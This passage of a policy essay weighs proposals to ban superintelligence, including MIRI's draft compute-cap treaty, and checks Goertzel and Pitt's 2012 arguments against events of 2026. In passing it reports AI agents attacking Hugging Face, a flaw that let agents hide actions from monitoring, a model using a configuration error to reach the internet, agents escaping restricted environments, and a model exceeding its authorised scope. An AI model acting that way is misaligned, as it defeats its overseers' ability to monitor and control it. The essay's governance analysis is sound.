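The ban on biological weapons is also an encouraging precedent for design tools, because countries banned the weapons while continuing to develop vaccines. The AI policy writer James Hughes argued that the ban was a poor model for banning AGI, since no country gave up peaceful biotechnology and nobody could draw a similar line through AGI research.

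### Restricting general systems and exempting narrow ones

On 22 October 2025, Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In a short introduction, the institute praises "innovative AI tools" for the health and prosperity they may bring.

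The supporters had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, alongside Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The statement is easy to sign partly because it leaves out how a government would recognise superintelligence in advance or stop another country from building it.

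In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to supply those details. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used in any new training run, with thresholds much lower than those in existing laws. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft treaty with a similar aim.

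| Computation for a new model | Rule in the draft | A past model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed | AlphaFold |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques | AlphaGo Master |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition makes an exception | DeepSeek-R1 |

People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

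To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The time that a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r}$$

where $C$ is the computation needed, $n$ is the number of chips and $r$ is the speed of each one. An H100 can perform about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them would therefore need a week for $10^{22}$ operations and two years for $10^{24}$, even if they always ran at full speed. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could break the rules, but only very slowly.

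Better algorithms would erode this protection, as they erode any compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, then in just over four years the small cluster could do in a week what takes it two years today. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, by one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

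The draft protects narrow AI less than its aims suggest. It defines AI broadly, and its thresholds apply to chess programs as well as chatbots. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that its director considers safe, including some above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto them. The rules would not cover a small model like AlphaFold, but a company that wanted to replicate the Go program AlphaGo Master would need permission from both governments.

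Small biological design tools would escape the rules too, so a government that adopted the draft would still need separate controls on them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, people would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computing. They accept these drawbacks because they expect the alternative to be much worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, instead of the one in ten they mention, would probably reject the agreement. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

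### Why Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban would fail

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI, whether they tried before or after an AGI Sputnik moment.

Before the moment, they thought, narrow AI would be too useful and too widespread to restrict. They could not imagine the US government making search engines go back to the standard of 1997 because better language processing might be a step towards AGI. Banks would not give up their trading programs while foreign competitors kept theirs. Even if the law allowed only simple statistical methods, they doubted anyone could stop a hedge fund programmer from secretly using something better. And if one country slowed down, others would speed up to take advantage.

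After the moment, everyone would see how valuable AGI was. Some countries might ban it, but others would keep developing it, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. Violations would also be hard to detect, because an AGI project might not be observable from a distance the way a nuclear test is. Goertzel and Pitt added that a failed ban could be worse than none, because the work would move to countries that cared less about ethics.

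Their one exception was the illusory Sputnik moment, after which technical problems might slow the work enough for governments to agree on treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

The first half of the argument is a convincing case against banning narrow AI, but almost nobody proposes that. It counts against a ban on AGI only if governments can't restrict general systems without restricting narrow ones too. Goertzel and Pitt believed they couldn't, because they could find no exact test to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem by limiting computation, which inspectors can measure, and making exceptions afterwards. This is workable, though companies would fight over the exceptions, and the limits would catch some harmless models.

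The premise about competition is stronger. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. So an agreement would eventually have to cover almost every country that could build such systems.

But rivals have accepted limits on valuable weapons before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The United States and the Soviet Union capped the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 and later removed thousands of warheads from service. Scher and colleagues cite these cases, but also note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. That treaty was still useful because it probably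 kept the number of nuclear states down, but partial success would not be enough for limits on superintelligence if a single superintelligence could end the world.

### Whether violations are still hard to detect

Detection has become much easier than it looked in 2012, when Goertzel and Pitt were thinking of projects like their own OpenCog, which a small team could develop on ordinary computers. Frontier developers now need thousands of specialised chips, made in a small number of factories. Gwern Branwen had already suggested that such factories would be easy to regulate. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size is very hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are.

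A small cluster of sixteen H100s uses only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens. It can't train a frontier model today, but each improvement in algorithms will let it do more. Theoretical research needs even less equipment.

Finding out what a data centre is doing is also harder than locating it, because the same chips can answer users' questions or train a more capable model. The draft therefore relies on inspectors with physical access until chipmakers can build secure monitoring into the chips. Even developers can overlook activity on their own machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

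Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. Suppose that a country gains $G$ if it cheats and gets away with it, loses $L$ if others catch it, and faces a probability $q$ of being caught. Cheating pays only if

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Deterring cheating requires detecting more than 50% of violations if the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. Goertzel and Pitt's argument is therefore strongest if governments believe that the first AGI would bring overwhelming power, since no ordinary sanction would then match the gain. But a government that thought AGI would probably destroy its builder too would expect to gain little by cheating, so agreement about the danger could help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

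### The AGI Nanny

Goertzel and Pitt also considered having an AI do the policing. Their "AGI Nanny" would have at least human-level intelligence and extensive powers of surveillance, but no goal of modifying itself radically. It would let science proceed fairly freely while forcibly preventing anyone from building highly advanced AGI too early. It would give up control once people understood how to build such AGI safely.

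They saw no reason in principle why this could not work, but recognised serious practical problems. It is unclear how such a system could come to power ethically, and it might behave unpredictably. It might also be no easier to build than the AGI it was supposed to prevent. With open-source software like OpenCog, one team could work on the Nanny while another used the same code to build a rapidly self-improving system.

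The Nanny's biggest weakness is that it offers no protection against the first AGI, because somebody has to build one before the Nanny can stop anyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more modest idea from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which AI systems would help enforce treaties. An AI inspector could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but be able to report only violations. A fairly narrow system might do part of this job, for example by searching satellite pictures and power records for undeclared data centres. Governments would still have to trust the inspector, which is difficult when developers can't reliably contain their own agents.

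### The pauses and talks of 2026

In 2026 many people inside the AI industry asked for slower progress, including the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to governments. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the speed of development and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, ANI (2026) reported. Outside evaluators may make development safer, but they don't slow it. Slowing down still depended on companies acting together, because one that slowed alone could fall behind.

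OpenAI voluntarily paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, for security reasons, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, it continued smaller training runs to test its new safeguards. OpenAI estimated that its stronger monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. A less careful competitor could avoid that burden.

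The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the flaws they had found.

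OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026). This may have been the most expensive of its decisions, since it gave up sales of a finished model. But a company can keep training and using a model it doesn't release, so shelving a release needn't slow development of the next model.

Goertzel and Pitt did not foresee that a leading developer would voluntarily stop work in the middle of a race, but the pauses support their view of competition more than they weaken it. Eleven days is a small part of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, and OpenAI resumed work as soon as it thought it had fixed the problem.

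The US government refused to slow the industry down. When he met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Goertzel and Pitt had expected governments to give this reason.

The two presidents nevertheless agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected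 the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Nothing Bessent described would limit training. But MIRI's draft has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the incident channel is such a step. The channel could lead to stricter limits if a worse incident than the one at Hugging Face frightened both governments. It could also let them appear to cooperate while their companies keep racing, which is close to what Goertzel and Pitt predicted.

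All these letters, pauses and talks concerned general-purpose models. OpenAI's pauses did not limit chess engines or weather models, and Amodei wanted to slow work on frontier models, not on medical scanners. Although hardly anyone was asking governments to hold back ordinary narrow AI by 2026, Goertzel and Pitt were right that governments would not do so.

Their exception may also apply for a reason they did not expect. They imagined that AGI itself would prove too difficult, but OpenAI stopped because it could not contain the systems it already had. If containment gets harder as models improve, developers may have to pause more often and for longer, which would give governments more time to negotiate. This will happen only if developers keep stopping when they find a problem and their competitors do the same.
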